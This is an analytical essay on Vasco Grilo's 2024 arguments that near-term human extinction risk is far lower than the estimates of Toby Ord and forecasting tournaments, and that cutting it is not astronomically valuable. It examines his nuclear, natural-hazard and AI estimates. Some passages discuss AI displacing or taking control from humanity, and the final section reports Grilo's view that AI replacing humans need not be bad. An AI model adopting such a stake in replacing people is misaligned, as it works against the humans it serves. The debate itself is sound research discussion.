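# Vasco Grilo's 2024 case that near-term extinction risk is low and that reducing it is not astronomically valuable

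## The claims Grilo made and the estimates he disputed

Vasco Grilo argued in 2024 that the best-known estimates of the risk of human extinction in the next few decades are too high, by a factor of about a hundred for artificial intelligence and more than a million for nuclear war. He also argued that even a real reduction in extinction risk need not be astronomically valuable. Grilo writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find out how money and careers can do the most good. When he published his work on nuclear war, he was a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for ways to feed people through catastrophes such as a nuclear winter, but he presented the views as his own.

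Many effective altruists, once including Grilo, have accepted the argument that reducing extinction risk is "astronomically cost-effective". They reason that the future could hold vastly more people than have ever lived, and that extinction would prevent all of those lives. A dollar that lowers the probability of extinction by even a minute amount would therefore save so many lives, on average, that ordinary charity looks negligible in comparison. The argument depends on people being able to lower extinction risk and on the future having a huge expected value (the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, all added up). It also depends on a way of combining the two, which is usually to multiply the reduction in risk by the expected value of the future.

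Grilo disputes both the estimates of near-term extinction risk and the practice of multiplying reductions in that risk by the value of the future. He does not dispute the size of the future. At the end of one long exchange, he still guessed that the future is astronomically valuable but that no intervention is astronomically cost-effective.

Grilo argued that reducing extinction risk is not astronomically valuable in his post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, of 9 June 2024. He argued that the risk is low mainly in his posts on war (January 2024) and nuclear war (February 2024). In a comment on the June post, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that someone could deny that averting extinction has astronomical value by saying that the risk itself is astronomically small, and that Grilo seemed to be making that claim separately. Grilo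 agreed that it was not the post's main point. He added that his guess for the risk over the next ten years, 10^-7, was nowhere near small enough to rule out astronomical value. Multiplying 10^-7 by 10^52 expected lives, roughly the future he works with, still gives 10^45 lives.

A reader can accept either of Grilo's claims and reject the other, and each leads to different advice. Grilo concluded from his low estimates of extinction risk that donors who care about extinction should favour work on AI over work on nuclear war, and that efforts to reduce nuclear deaths should face an ordinary cost-benefit test. His doubt that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable would also apply to work on AI.

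### The published risk estimates

Grilo most often disputes the figures of the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about 1 in 6 and broke it down by cause. He warned that the numbers were orders of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) thought even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Grilo's estimates differ from Ord's by far more than a factor of three.

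Ord revisited his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but issued no new ones because he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. For AI and pandemics, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He also recalled that he had not rated the risk from nuclear war above 1 in 1,000 because he knew of no scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. The 1 in 1,000 therefore seems to be an allowance for unknown routes to these outcomes, which makes it hard to dispute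 with a calculation that covers only known ones.

The other disputed figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts in fields relevant to these risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, argued, and could revise their forecasts. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert's final forecast was a 6 % chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster's was 1 %. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) reported large disagreement among the 169 forecasters and minimal convergence after they had argued.

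| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe, 2021 to 2120 | Tournament medians: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | about 1 in 6 | 1 % (superforecasters), 6 % (domain experts) |
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1.0 % (all participants) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.074 % (superforecasters), 0.55 % (domain experts) |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 % for all natural hazards except pathogens (all participants) |
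| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | within the 0.005 % for natural hazards |

The medians for all participants come from Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024), where he gives them as yearly rates and leaves out forecasts of exactly zero. The table converts these rates to cumulative risks over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

Nuclear war, supervolcanoes and asteroids together make up well under a hundredth of Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, so the total would barely change if Grilo were right about all three. Most of the total comes from AI, engineered pandemics (1 in 30), unforeseen man-made risks (1 in 30) and other man-made risks (1 in 50). The dispute over AI therefore matters far more to the overall figure, even though the estimates there differ by a factor of only about a hundred.

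Grilo compares risks per year, so the estimates for a century need converting to annual risks. If the risk is the same every year, a total risk R over n years corresponds to an annual risk of 1 - (1 - R)^(1/n). For Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI over 100 years, this is 1 - 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105 % a year. Dividing by 100 would give 0.1 %, and for smaller risks the two methods barely differ.

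The assumption of a constant rate can matter more. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.001 % by 2030, 0.01 % by 2050 and 0.074 % by 2100. The average annual rates are then 1.25 × 10^-6, 3.57 × 10^-6 and 9.49 × 10^-6, so the choice of end date alone can change the comparison more than sevenfold. Grilo used the 2050 forecast, which best fits his period of 2025 to 2050. He was less consistent with Ord's nuclear figure, which he took as 1 in 1,000 for the century in February. In a comment addressed to Ord, he started from half that, and the ratio he reported there is half as large.

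### Extinction risk and existential risk

A harder problem is that the table's two columns measure different things. Extinction risk is the probability that humans die out within a stated period. Existential risk, in Ord's sense, is the probability of losing humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. If every extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, existential risk must be at least as high as extinction risk. Some of the gap between Ord's figures and Grilo's may then be due to the difference in definitions.

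For AI, that share could be large. MichaelA could not tell from the book whether Ord's 1 in 10 covered only systems that seize control against their makers' wishes or also systems that faithfully serve a power-hungry owner. A permanent dictatorship backed by AI would count fully towards existential risk but would not add to extinction risk.

The same goes for nuclear war. The researcher Carl Shulman told Grilo that he too considers Ord's nuclear figure too high as an estimate of extinction. But Shulman thinks most of the existential risk from a nuclear war is indirect, because the war could release hidden stocks of biological weapons or leave a single dictatorship in charge when powerful AI arrives. Even a careful estimate of direct extinction leaves out these indirect risks.

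Grilo also disagrees with Ord in thinking that human extinction would very probably not be an existential catastrophe. If an impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs wiped out humanity, he gives only a 0.0513% chance that no comparably capable species would evolve while the Earth stays habitable. If AI displaced humanity, he would expect suitable successors. On these assumptions, existential risk from an asteroid could be far below extinction risk. He concedes that his figures and Ord's are not directly comparable, but still concludes that Ord greatly overestimated the danger.

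The tournament is a fairer comparison because it asked about extinction. Its threshold was slightly looser than Grilo's, since it counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction and he means no survivors. The medians don't show how widely the forecasts varied. Excluding zeros, Grilo found that the 95th-percentile forecast was about 5,800 times the 5th-percentile forecast for nuclear war, and about 489,000 times for AI. Ten of the 161 nuclear forecasts were exactly zero, eight of them from superforecasters. Grilo calls a forecast of zero unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely sure, and supposes that these people meant "astronomically low". If so, a small minority of forecasters shared his view, with 13 of the 161 forecasts implying an annual risk of 1.28 × 10^-13 or less.

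### The calculation behind "astronomical" value

In the June post Grilo sets out the reasoning he rejects as a single product:

2.17 × 10^-13 of risk removed per dollar × 1.40 × 10^52 expected lives = 3.04 × 10^39 lives per dollar.

That is some 10^28 times the number of people who have ever lived, for one dollar.

The first number is the median of a set of funding bars that Grilo collected, which are people's guesses at the smallest reduction in existential risk per dollar that would make a project worth funding. The median is about $460 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk, but the guesses vary widely. A forum writer called Linch suggested $300 million to $1 billion for the same reduction and called the figures off-the-cuff, while Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave a deliberately conservative bar equivalent to $20 billion. The bars refer to existential risk, and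 Grilo assumes that people would have given similar ones for extinction risk.

This input is hard to reconcile with his own probabilities. At 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar, less than half a million dollars would eliminate the entire 10^-7 risk of extinction that he estimates for the next ten years. However, the figure comes from other people's argument, which Grilo is reconstructing.

The number of expected lives is based on Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. For each of several scenarios, Newberry multiplied the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of people who could live per century. If humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts a million years, with about 11 billion lives per century, the total is about 10^14. Settling the Solar System raises it to about 10^27. The largest estimate, 10^54, assumes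 digital people powered by starlight in every galaxy humanity could reach, with 10^44 lives per century for 10^10 centuries.

Grilo took 10^54 as his upper limit and 10^23 as his lower limit. He attributes the lower limit to Newberry's example of "an extremely conservative reader", who gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and settlement beyond it no chance. Newberry prints 10^28 for this reader, but the stated inputs (10^-4 times 10^27) multiply to 10^23. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a lower limit of 10^28 would only raise the final average from 1.40 × 10^52 to 1.67 × 10^52.

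Grilo assumed a loguniform distribution between the limits, in which every factor of ten is equally likely, so a future of 10^30 to 10^31 lives has the same probability as one of 10^50 to 10^51. The probability density at a value v, with limits a and b, is 1/(v × ln(b/a)). Multiplying this by v leaves the constant 1/ln(b/a), and integrating that from a to b gives a mean of (b - a)/ln(b/a). Here the mean is 10^54 divided by 71.4, or 1.40 × 10^52.

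The mean of such a distribution is a poor indicator of a typical outcome. The median is about 3 × 10^38 lives, and nine tenths of the mean comes from outcomes within a factor of ten of the maximum, which have a combined probability of about 3 %. Newberry's own overall estimate was much lower, on the order of 10^30 lives.

Still, the conclusion does not depend on digital people in distant galaxies. With 10^30 lives, the product is about 2 × 10^17 lives per dollar. With the Earth-bound 10^14, it is about 22 lives per dollar, while charity evaluators regard a few thousand dollars per life as very good value. The result would be ordinary only if the future were very small. Grilo disputes the multiplication, which assumes that a cut in near-term extinction risk raises the expected value of the future in the same proportion. He thinks the probability taken from extinction would go mostly to futures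 barely better than early extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He gave a 1 % chance of being correct to an estimate that a technologically mature civilisation could support 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He then calculated that reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^-20) would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

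Grilo noticed that Bostrom's arithmetic is wrong. One per cent of 10^52 lives is 10^50, and multiplying that by the risk reduction of 10^-20 gives 10^30 lives, which is 10^21 times a billion. Bostrom had written 10^11, so he understated his case by a factor of ten billion. Grilo considers this a nitpick. His substantive objection is that Bostrom picks the size of the risk reduction without regard to the value at stake, as though reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point were equally easy whether it led to a slightly longer human history or to 10^52 lives.

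## How he estimated the risk from war, nuclear war and natural disasters

### Extrapolating from past wars

No war has come close to killing everyone, so Grilo had to extrapolate. He fitted curves to data on how deadly the worst years of war have been, then extended them to estimate the chance of a year in which everyone dies. He treats the result as a prior, an estimate from historical data that leaves out anything specific to nuclear weapons.

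Grilo was responding to the researcher Stephen Clare, who had put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%. Clare relied on a power law, a distribution in which the probability of an event falls only slowly as its size increases. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller had fitted one to past wars, and it gave each new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion combatants. Grilo suspected that the probability of extreme death tolls falls faster than a power law implies, if only because deaths can't exceed the population.

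His data came from the Correlates of War project, which records combatants' deaths from fighting, disease and starvation between 1816 and 2014. He divided each year's deaths by the world population, kept the worst tenth of the years and fitted 111 types of distribution to them. For each distribution, he calculated the probability that combatant deaths in a year reach half the world population, which would mean extinction on his assumption that as many civilians die as combatants. He multiplied that by 10% because he had fitted only the worst tenth of the years. The median annual probability across the 100 best-fitting distributions was 6.36 × 10^-14.

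This long extrapolation rests on very little data. The worst tenth of 199 years is about 20 years, and 12 of them fell during the two world wars. In the deadliest year, combatant deaths were 0.150 % of the population, so extinction would be more than 300 times deadlier than any year in the record. Most of the curves fit the 20 years closely but diverge widely beyond them, giving estimates of extinction risk from zero to 2.95 % a year. A power law gives 0.0122 %, almost the same as the 0.0124 % a year implied by Clare's estimate. A generalised Pareto distribution, a broader family that includes curves with a built-in maximum, gives exactly zero.

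Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, told Grilo that a close match of this kind is a poor test for such data and that nobody should believe estimates so far out. Grilo accepts that his figure could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Median against mean

The mean over the same 100 curves is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times the median, so the estimate depends mainly on whether one uses the mean or the median.

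The researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for something close to the mean. If ten curves are equally plausible beforehand and the data do little to separate them, the probability of extinction is the mean of the curves' estimates, weighted by the probability that each curve is correct. A few high estimates will dominate that mean, and Greenblatt thinks they should, because the risk of an extreme event comes mostly from the possibility that extreme events are more common than they look.

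Grilo replied that taking the mean discards the information in low estimates. For example, seven estimates that start at 10 % and fall by factors of ten to 10^-7 have a median of 0.01 % and a mean of 1.59 %, and the mean would hardly change if the lowest four were a million times smaller. He also noted that medians have outperformed means on the forecasting site Metaculus. In his own results, the 33 best-fitting curves all give estimates below 10^-13, and adding the next best, which gives 0.0219 %, raises the mean to about 6 × 10^-6.

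Greenblatt has the stronger argument. The curves are rival accounts of the same thing, as Grilo partly conceded, so their probabilities should add up in the way Greenblatt describes. Grilo can fairly dispute giving every curve the same weight. If the annual extinction risk were 2.95 %, as one curve implies, humanity would have had about a 0.3 % chance of surviving the 199 years in the dataset, so that curve deserves very little weight. But the power law implies a 98 % chance of surviving the same period, so it can't be discounted on those grounds.

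Suppose, then, that someone gives the power law a credence of only 1 % and assumes that every other curve gives zero:

0.01 × 1.22 × 10^-4 = 1.22 × 10^-6 a year.

That is about 19 million times Grilo's prior. Credence in the power law would have to be about 1 in 2 billion to reduce its contribution to 6.36 × 10^-14.

Grilo answers arguments like this by saying that a model's weight should depend on what it predicts, and that a high extinction risk conflicts with the low prior from past conflicts. This is circular when the low prior is itself in dispute. His point about the power law is better. Under a power law, a war that kills 800 million people is exactly as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that kills 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, which is impossible. The power law must therefore stop holding somewhere, though we can't infer from this how sharply it does so.

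He also found that a curve with a yearly extinction risk as high as 0.0122 % implies at least a 14.8 % chance of extinction once a war has killed a tenth of humanity in a year. Clare thought this chance was high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and wondered whether his own estimate was ten times too large. Grilo answered that the estimate should be cut by more than that, because a curve that puts the same chance at 1.44 % gives a yearly risk of only 3.41 × 10^-7. This is a good reason to go below Clare's estimate, but it doesn't justify going as low as 6.36 × 10^-14, which is another 5 million times lower.

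### Have wars changed?

Clare accepted that his original estimate was too high but thought Grilo's was too low. He thought the Second World War was so large partly because of globalisation and new weapons, and that the range of possible wars had changed again since. Grilo's prior implies about one extinction-level war every 15 trillion years. Clare could not reconcile that with 12,000 nuclear warheads, continuing bioweapons research and a nuclear power at war with a country that NATO supports.

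Grilo replied that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike has shrunk by 89% since 1962, and that the share of humanity dying in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries, even though weapons improved. This is some evidence about ordinary wars, but weak evidence about an all-out nuclear war, because the record doesn't include one.

He also distrusts the feeling that such a small number must be wrong. He suspects that when people don't understand how an event would come about, they default to guesses between 1 % and 99 %. That range covers 98 % of the scale from 0 to 1, but a probability can be any number of orders of magnitude below 1 %. The nuclear forecasts he disputes are already below 1 %, so this habit can explain them only if it inflates the intermediate steps, such as the chance of extinction given a very large war. The fact that a probability can be far below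 1 % is also not evidence that the true risk is that low.

### The longer record

In June 2024 Grilo repeated the exercise in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, using a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue, guessed what share of deaths it captures and warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Based on Brecke's guesses, Grilo assumed that the share was 4 % in 1400, 10 % in 1700, 90 % in 1900 and 100 % in 2000, and scaled up the recorded deaths accordingly. This multiplies deaths in the 1630s almost twelvefold, so the worst years fall in the Thirty Years' War instead of the world wars.

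The median over the fitted distributions was now zero, the mean 0.592 % a year and the 95th percentile 5.02 % (4.92 % in his table). Grilo rejects the 5.02 % figure because it implies humanity had a 3.61 × 10^-14 chance of surviving those 601 years. The estimates from the two best-known curves also changed, with the power law's falling from 0.0122 % in the January analysis to zero and the generalised Pareto's rising from zero to 0.0350 %. He had earlier cited statistical theory in favour of the generalised Pareto, but this time he judged from the graph that it fitted badly.

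Faced with this spread, he put more weight on a simpler method and fitted only power laws, each to a smaller set of the worst years. If x is the share of humanity killed in a year, a power law has the form

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the distribution's minimum and α sets how fast large events become rare. Extinction means x = 1, so its probability is m^α. Fitted to the worst 48 % of years, this gives roughly Clare's 0.0124 %. With only the years above 0.1 % of the population, it gives about 0.001 %, and with the worst 32 years it gives 8.98 × 10^-12. These results imply that α rises from about 1 to about 4. A tenfold increase in the share killed is then about ten thousand times rarer, where the first fit made it ten times rarer.

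Grilo prefers the last result because the most extreme years are the most relevant to extinction, and he thinks 32 years are enough for a reliable fit. But in a later comment he reported that using 33 years gives 1.72 × 10^-10, so adding one year makes the estimated risk 19 times as high. Because the Thirty Years' War ran from 1618 to 1648, it may account for much of the sample, and its death toll depends on Brecke's guess.

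### The nuclear estimate, step by step

For nuclear war Grilo added an inside view, an estimate built from the causal steps of the case. For a random year from 2025 to 2050 he multiplied three probabilities:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10^-6 = 5.53 × 10^-10.

The first, 1.31 %, is the yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war. It comes from a Metaculus forecast of 29 % before 2050, spread evenly over 26 years. It is close to the historical rate of one year in 79.

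The second, 4.22 %, is the chance that a war with at least one detonation leaves the world producing too little food. Grilo simulated a million such wars. He chose a distribution for the number of detonations to match Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 39 % chance of more than 100 and an 11 % chance of more than 1,000. He used another distribution for the share of weapons aimed at cities and similar targets, and an average yield of 121 kilotons. The fires would send soot into the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight. Two groups of climate modellers disagree by a factor of 68 about the amount of soot, so he used a wide distribution fitted to both estimates.

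A simulated war counted as a food failure if it produced more than 84.2 million tonnes of soot. Grilo calculated that food would then fall below 1,910 kilocalories per person per day, assuming people shared it equally, ate all the livestock feed and wasted nothing at home. About 320 average weapons on cities would produce that much soot at the higher soot estimate, but it would take about 22,000 at the lower one, more than the 12,500 warheads that existed. The 4.22% figure therefore depends heavily on how much credence the higher estimate deserves.

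The third probability, 10^-6, is the chance of extinction given that food failure. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so their average extinction risk is 1 in a million per year. A commenter named Michael objected that this is a species' risk in any year, whereas Grilo needed the risk in a year of global famine. Michael added that, by Grilo's reasoning, humans face a risk of 10^-6 with or without a nuclear war, so nuclear war adds no risk.

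Grilo replied that modern humans, who produce about 3,500 kilocalories per person per day, are far safer than a typical mammal and would be in a comparable position only during such a famine. This resolves the paradox but doesn't justify his figure. If mammals die out mainly in rare terrible years, their risk in those years is far above the average, and he is estimating the risk in such a year. He also cites a guess by the climate scientist Luke Oman that a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would have a 0.001 % to 0.01 % chance of causing extinction. This is 10 to 100 times Grilo's own figure, but he considers the two compatible because his threshold is lower. However, his figure has to cover every war above that threshold, including those as bad as the one Oman considered.

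Most of the disagreement over direct extinction is about this third factor. The first two multiply to 0.0553 % a year. For famine alone to produce the superforecasters' estimate of the risk up to 2050, a food failure would need about a 1 in 150 chance of killing everyone, or about 1 in 55 to produce Ord's figure.

Grilo finally combined the inside view with his war prior by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

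√(6.36 × 10^-14 × 5.53 × 10^-10) = 5.93 × 10^-12 a year.

This lowers the inside-view estimate by a factor of 93. Greenblatt's argument applies here too. Anyone who gives that estimate a 50% chance of being right should put the risk at no less than half its value, or about 2.8 × 10^-10.

### Can anyone be that sure?

A commenter named Thomas asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion independent predictions of this kind and expect to be wrong only once. Thomas argued that most of the risk comes from things the model leaves out. If there is a 10 % chance that the true risk exceeds 0.001 %, the estimate must be at least 0.0001 %. Before 2008, standard models made mass defaults on mortgage securities look practically impossible, but the defaults happened because the models were wrong.

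Grilo thought complexity alone didn't rule out extremely low probabilities, since human bodies are complicated too and people readily call a ten-metre person astronomically unlikely. He said that his estimate of 10^-6 already allowed for unknown dangers and would otherwise have been much lower. For the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk. Grilo would find that very surprising, but Thomas didn't find it surprising at all, given how little risk the model contains.

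The dispute continued in the comments on Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, where someone asked how Grilo could admit that extinction was possible and still arrive at about 1 in 160 billion. Grilo answered that there are infinitely many orders of magnitude below that number, so he could be very uncertain and still have a low best guess. That is possible, but the chance that the risk is much higher affects an average far more than the chance that it is much lower.

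Linch, the forum writer who had proposed one of the funding bars, pressed the point about human height. Linch argued that people can rule out anyone growing tall enough to reach the Sun without a fitted curve, because they know about the limits set by muscle strength, food, oxygen and lifespan. With only a curve, Linch would not rule out even a height of 242 cm at odds of a million to one. Grilo replied that his method is based on the extreme cases and would not have ruled out that height either, since the 33rd tallest person on record was 242 cm. He granted that the conflict data leave it unclear whether the yearly risk is above or below 10^-9. But he asked for a concrete scenario that would bring the risk near Ord's figures, and Linch had no model to offer.

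The nuclear case lacks the physical limits that rule out the giant in Linch's comparison. Grilo's 10^-6 rests instead on an analogy with other mammals. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that the whole subject is deeply uncertain because extinction would need events that are historically very rare or entirely new. Someone can reject Grilo's estimate, which runs to the twelfth decimal place, on these grounds and still think that Ord's figure for direct extinction is too high.

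### The indirect danger

Carl Shulman does think so, but he thinks the main danger of nuclear war is its indirect effects, through released bioweapons or an AI-backed dictatorship. A comment under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* adds a more direct route, in which future bioweapons and drone swarms kill the survivors in their bunkers.

Grilo had anticipated part of this. He argued that his war prior already covers knock-on effects, because the data include deaths from disease and starvation, and he complained that advocates of high risk tend to retreat to less understood dangers once the better understood ones prove small. He told Shulman that the crucial question was the likelihood of a permanent dictatorship. He said he would not be surprised if the chance of nuclear war causing one through AI this century were below 10^-8, but Shulman did not consider the possibility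 remote.

Past deaths from typhus and hunger are not evidence about AI-backed dictatorships, so the war prior can't settle this question. The 10^-8 figure is also hard to defend. If Grilo's 1.31% yearly chance of a wartime nuclear detonation held until 2100, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. For the 10^-8 figure to hold, the chance that such a war led to a permanent dictatorship would have to be below about 1 in 60 million. Grilo did acknowledge that whether near-term extinction risk is a good guide to the long-term importance of nuclear war is a crucial question.

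### Asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes

For impacts Grilo relied on Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, who counted only objects about 100 km across. One of these would release enough energy to kill everything on the Earth's surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. Giant asteroids would generally give centuries of warning, so Salotti considers giant comets on long orbits the greater threat. There may be about 1.5 of them on paths that cross the Earth's, each returning every 165,000 years or so, with a 2.4 × 10^-9 chance of a hit per visit. Over a century that gives

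1.5 × (100/165,000) × 2.4 × 10^-9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^-12,

or 2.20 × 10^-14 a year.

The estimate depends largely on the size threshold. Salotti argues that the impact of a 10 km object, about the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, would leave some places where people could survive. Ord's book implies a chance of about 1.33 × 10^-8 per century that an object above 10 km hits the Earth. If every such impact caused extinction, the yearly risk would be about 6,000 times Grilo's figure, but still only 1/75 of Ord's. One of Grilo's reviewers guessed that comets above 10 km might have a 20 % chance of causing extinction and be 500 times as common as the giant comets, which would make the estimate 100 times as high.

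Grilo estimated the annual extinction risk from supervolcanoes at 3.38 × 10^-14. He multiplied the rate of eruptions larger than the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago by a 0.25% chance of extreme cooling and the same 10^-6 chance of extinction.

| Cause | Ord's existential risk per year | Grilo's extinction risk per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1.00 × 10^-5 | 5.93 × 10^-12 | 1.69 million |
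| Supervolcanoes | 1.00 × 10^-6 | 3.38 × 10^-14 | 29.6 million |
| Asteroids and comets | 1.00 × 10^-8 | 2.20 × 10^-14 | 455,000 |

Humanity's survival so far doesn't show which of the two columns is right about natural disasters. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used the long history of the genus *Homo* to conclude that the yearly risk from all natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000. Ord's figures for volcanoes and impacts add up to slightly less than that, and Grilo's are far below it.

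## How he estimated the risk from AI

For AI, Grilo had no record of past deaths to extrapolate and no physical chain of events like the one from nuclear warheads to soot to famine. His estimate fell by a factor of about 37,000 between October 2022 and June 2024, and he explained only part of the drop.

| When | What Grilo estimated | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | extinction through AI: 2.84% this century | about 3.7 × 10^-4 |
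| February 2024 | extinction through AI in a random year from 2025 to 2050 | 10^-5 |
| 4 June 2024 | extinction from any cause, as a yearly rate for the next ten years | 10^-7 |
| After 9 June 2024 | extinction from any cause: 10^-7 in total over the next ten years | 10^-8 |

The first yearly figure comes from spreading the risk evenly over 2023 to 2100. The two June figures are upper limits on Grilo's estimate for AI because they cover all causes, though he said that AI drives them.

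The 2022 figure comes from Grilo's *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*. He took Metaculus forecasts of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% or more than 95% of humanity, and combined them with guesses, mostly by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, about how likely the survivors would be to die out. Nearly all of the 2.84% came from the forecast of a 7.2% chance that AI would kill more than 95% of people. Grilo pointed out that the forecasts contradicted each other, since they gave only a 4.16% chance of losing that many people from any cause.

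At that point he and Ord largely agreed about priorities. AI made up 66.6% of Grilo's total risk and 60% of Ord's. Grilo gave nuclear war about twelve times the share that Ord did. Sixteen months later, he had cut his nuclear estimate by a factor of more than six million and his AI estimate by a factor of about 37.

### What he explained

In his February 2024 post on nuclear war, Grilo used the average extinction rate of mammals, 10^-6 a year, as his prior for AI, as he had for famine. He then raised it to 10^-5 to allow for "inside view considerations", which he did not spell out. This is 1/105 of the yearly risk implied by Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the century.

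By June he was adjusting the same prior down instead of up. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, was negotiating a bet with him and asked how he had reached an extinction risk of 10^-7 a year. Grilo said he took a tenth of 10^-6 because humans "currently have tight control of AI development". He had also seen no detailed quantitative model that persuaded him of a much higher risk. To match the result, he guessed a 0.1% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance of extinction if it did. These multiply to 10^-7, but for the whole period to 2027 rather than per year.

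He gave a reason for going below the prior, but not for abandoning the considerations that had put him above it four months earlier. There seems to be no reason for the last tenfold drop. On 4 June, he gave 10^-7 as the annual risk over the next ten years. In the comments on the 9 June post, he gave it as the total risk over ten years, "around 10^-8 per year". The number stayed the same while its unit changed, so this may be a slip.

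The figures could be consistent if the risk is tiny now and rises later, although Grilo did not offer this explanation. The February estimate is an average over 26 years, and the June ones cover only about the first ten. If the total risk over those ten years is 10^-7, the other sixteen would need about 1.6 × 10^-5 a year to bring the average up to 10^-5. His word "currently" fits this reading. But the annual risk would have to rise about 1,600-fold, and the low June number would then be a poor guide to the next few decades.

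### Mammals and newcomers

Grilo thinks the best evidence about the risk from AI is how other species have died out. He relies on *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which compares disasters that killed a large share of humanity with extinctions of species. According to Steinhardt, most species die out because of an unfamiliar species they have had no chance to adapt to, a natural disaster or change of climate, or habitat loss caused by one of these. The unfamiliar species must also be able to spread without its victim, since a parasite that needs its host has a harder time eliminating it.

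Grilo thinks natural disasters threaten humans much less than they threaten other animals. However, he takes the threat from advanced AI seriously if it counts as a new species, and he thinks the greatest risk from AI is natural selection favouring AIs over humans.

This is a sensible choice of reference class, but the mammal average has the same weakness here as in the famine estimate: it covers all the years of a species' existence, and in nearly all of them no superior competitor turns up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that newcomers cause half of mammal extinctions and that a species meets a dangerous one every 100,000 years. The yearly risk from newcomers is then 5 × 10^-7, but the risk per encounter is

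5 × 10^-7 × 100,000 = 0.05.

A species that knew it was about to meet such a competitor should therefore expect a 5% chance of extinction. If encounters were rarer, the same average lifespan would imply a higher risk from each one. The average lifespan alone is compatible with almost any risk per encounter. Someone who expects no powerful AI for a long time can still defend a low yearly risk, but only by relying on a forecast about AI, for which the mammal data provide no evidence.

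Colbourn similarly objected that the lifespan of mammals was irrelevant because the last million years contained almost no significant technology. He thought it more relevant that *Homo sapiens* had wiped out the less intelligent hominids. Grilo replied that it was unclear whether extinction risk had risen in the past century, since his estimate of nuclear extinction risk was far below the mammal average. This reply addresses technology in general but not the point about hominids.

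He also recommended priors that the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff had drawn from several reference classes. These put the chance of AI gaining control of humanity's current resources between 5% and 60%, depending on the class. AI could gain that control without causing human extinction, which Freitas-Groff thought less likely after the analysis than before.

A commenter on Grilo's post about war had tested his method by applying it to AI. Someone using it could count the people killed by machines in traffic and factory accidents, find that they are a tiny share of humanity, and conclude that AI, as another machine, will almost certainly never kill everyone. The commenter thought this would be a mistake because it treats advanced AI like cars, and suspected that people who fear human extinction from war are also thinking of a new kind of war.

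Grilo agreed about car accidents, since their statistics leave out the factors that could make AI lethal, but he answered that past wars do resemble future ones. He held that past deaths in wars and terrorist attacks are strong evidence against extinction through an AI war or an AI terrorist attack. This argument requires judging, before fitting any curve, whether the mechanism is similar enough for the data to count. That judgement is much easier to defend for a war between two human armies than for a war in which an AI fights for itself, because the dataset has no example of an AI doing so.

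### Would replacement be bad?

Grilo does not think it would necessarily be bad if AI replaced humans. As a utilitarian, he thinks we should maximise total expected happiness minus suffering, whoever feels it, and he would be surprised if humans were the most efficient way to produce welfare in the long run. He still thinks minimising near-term extinction risk from AI is a good rule of thumb.

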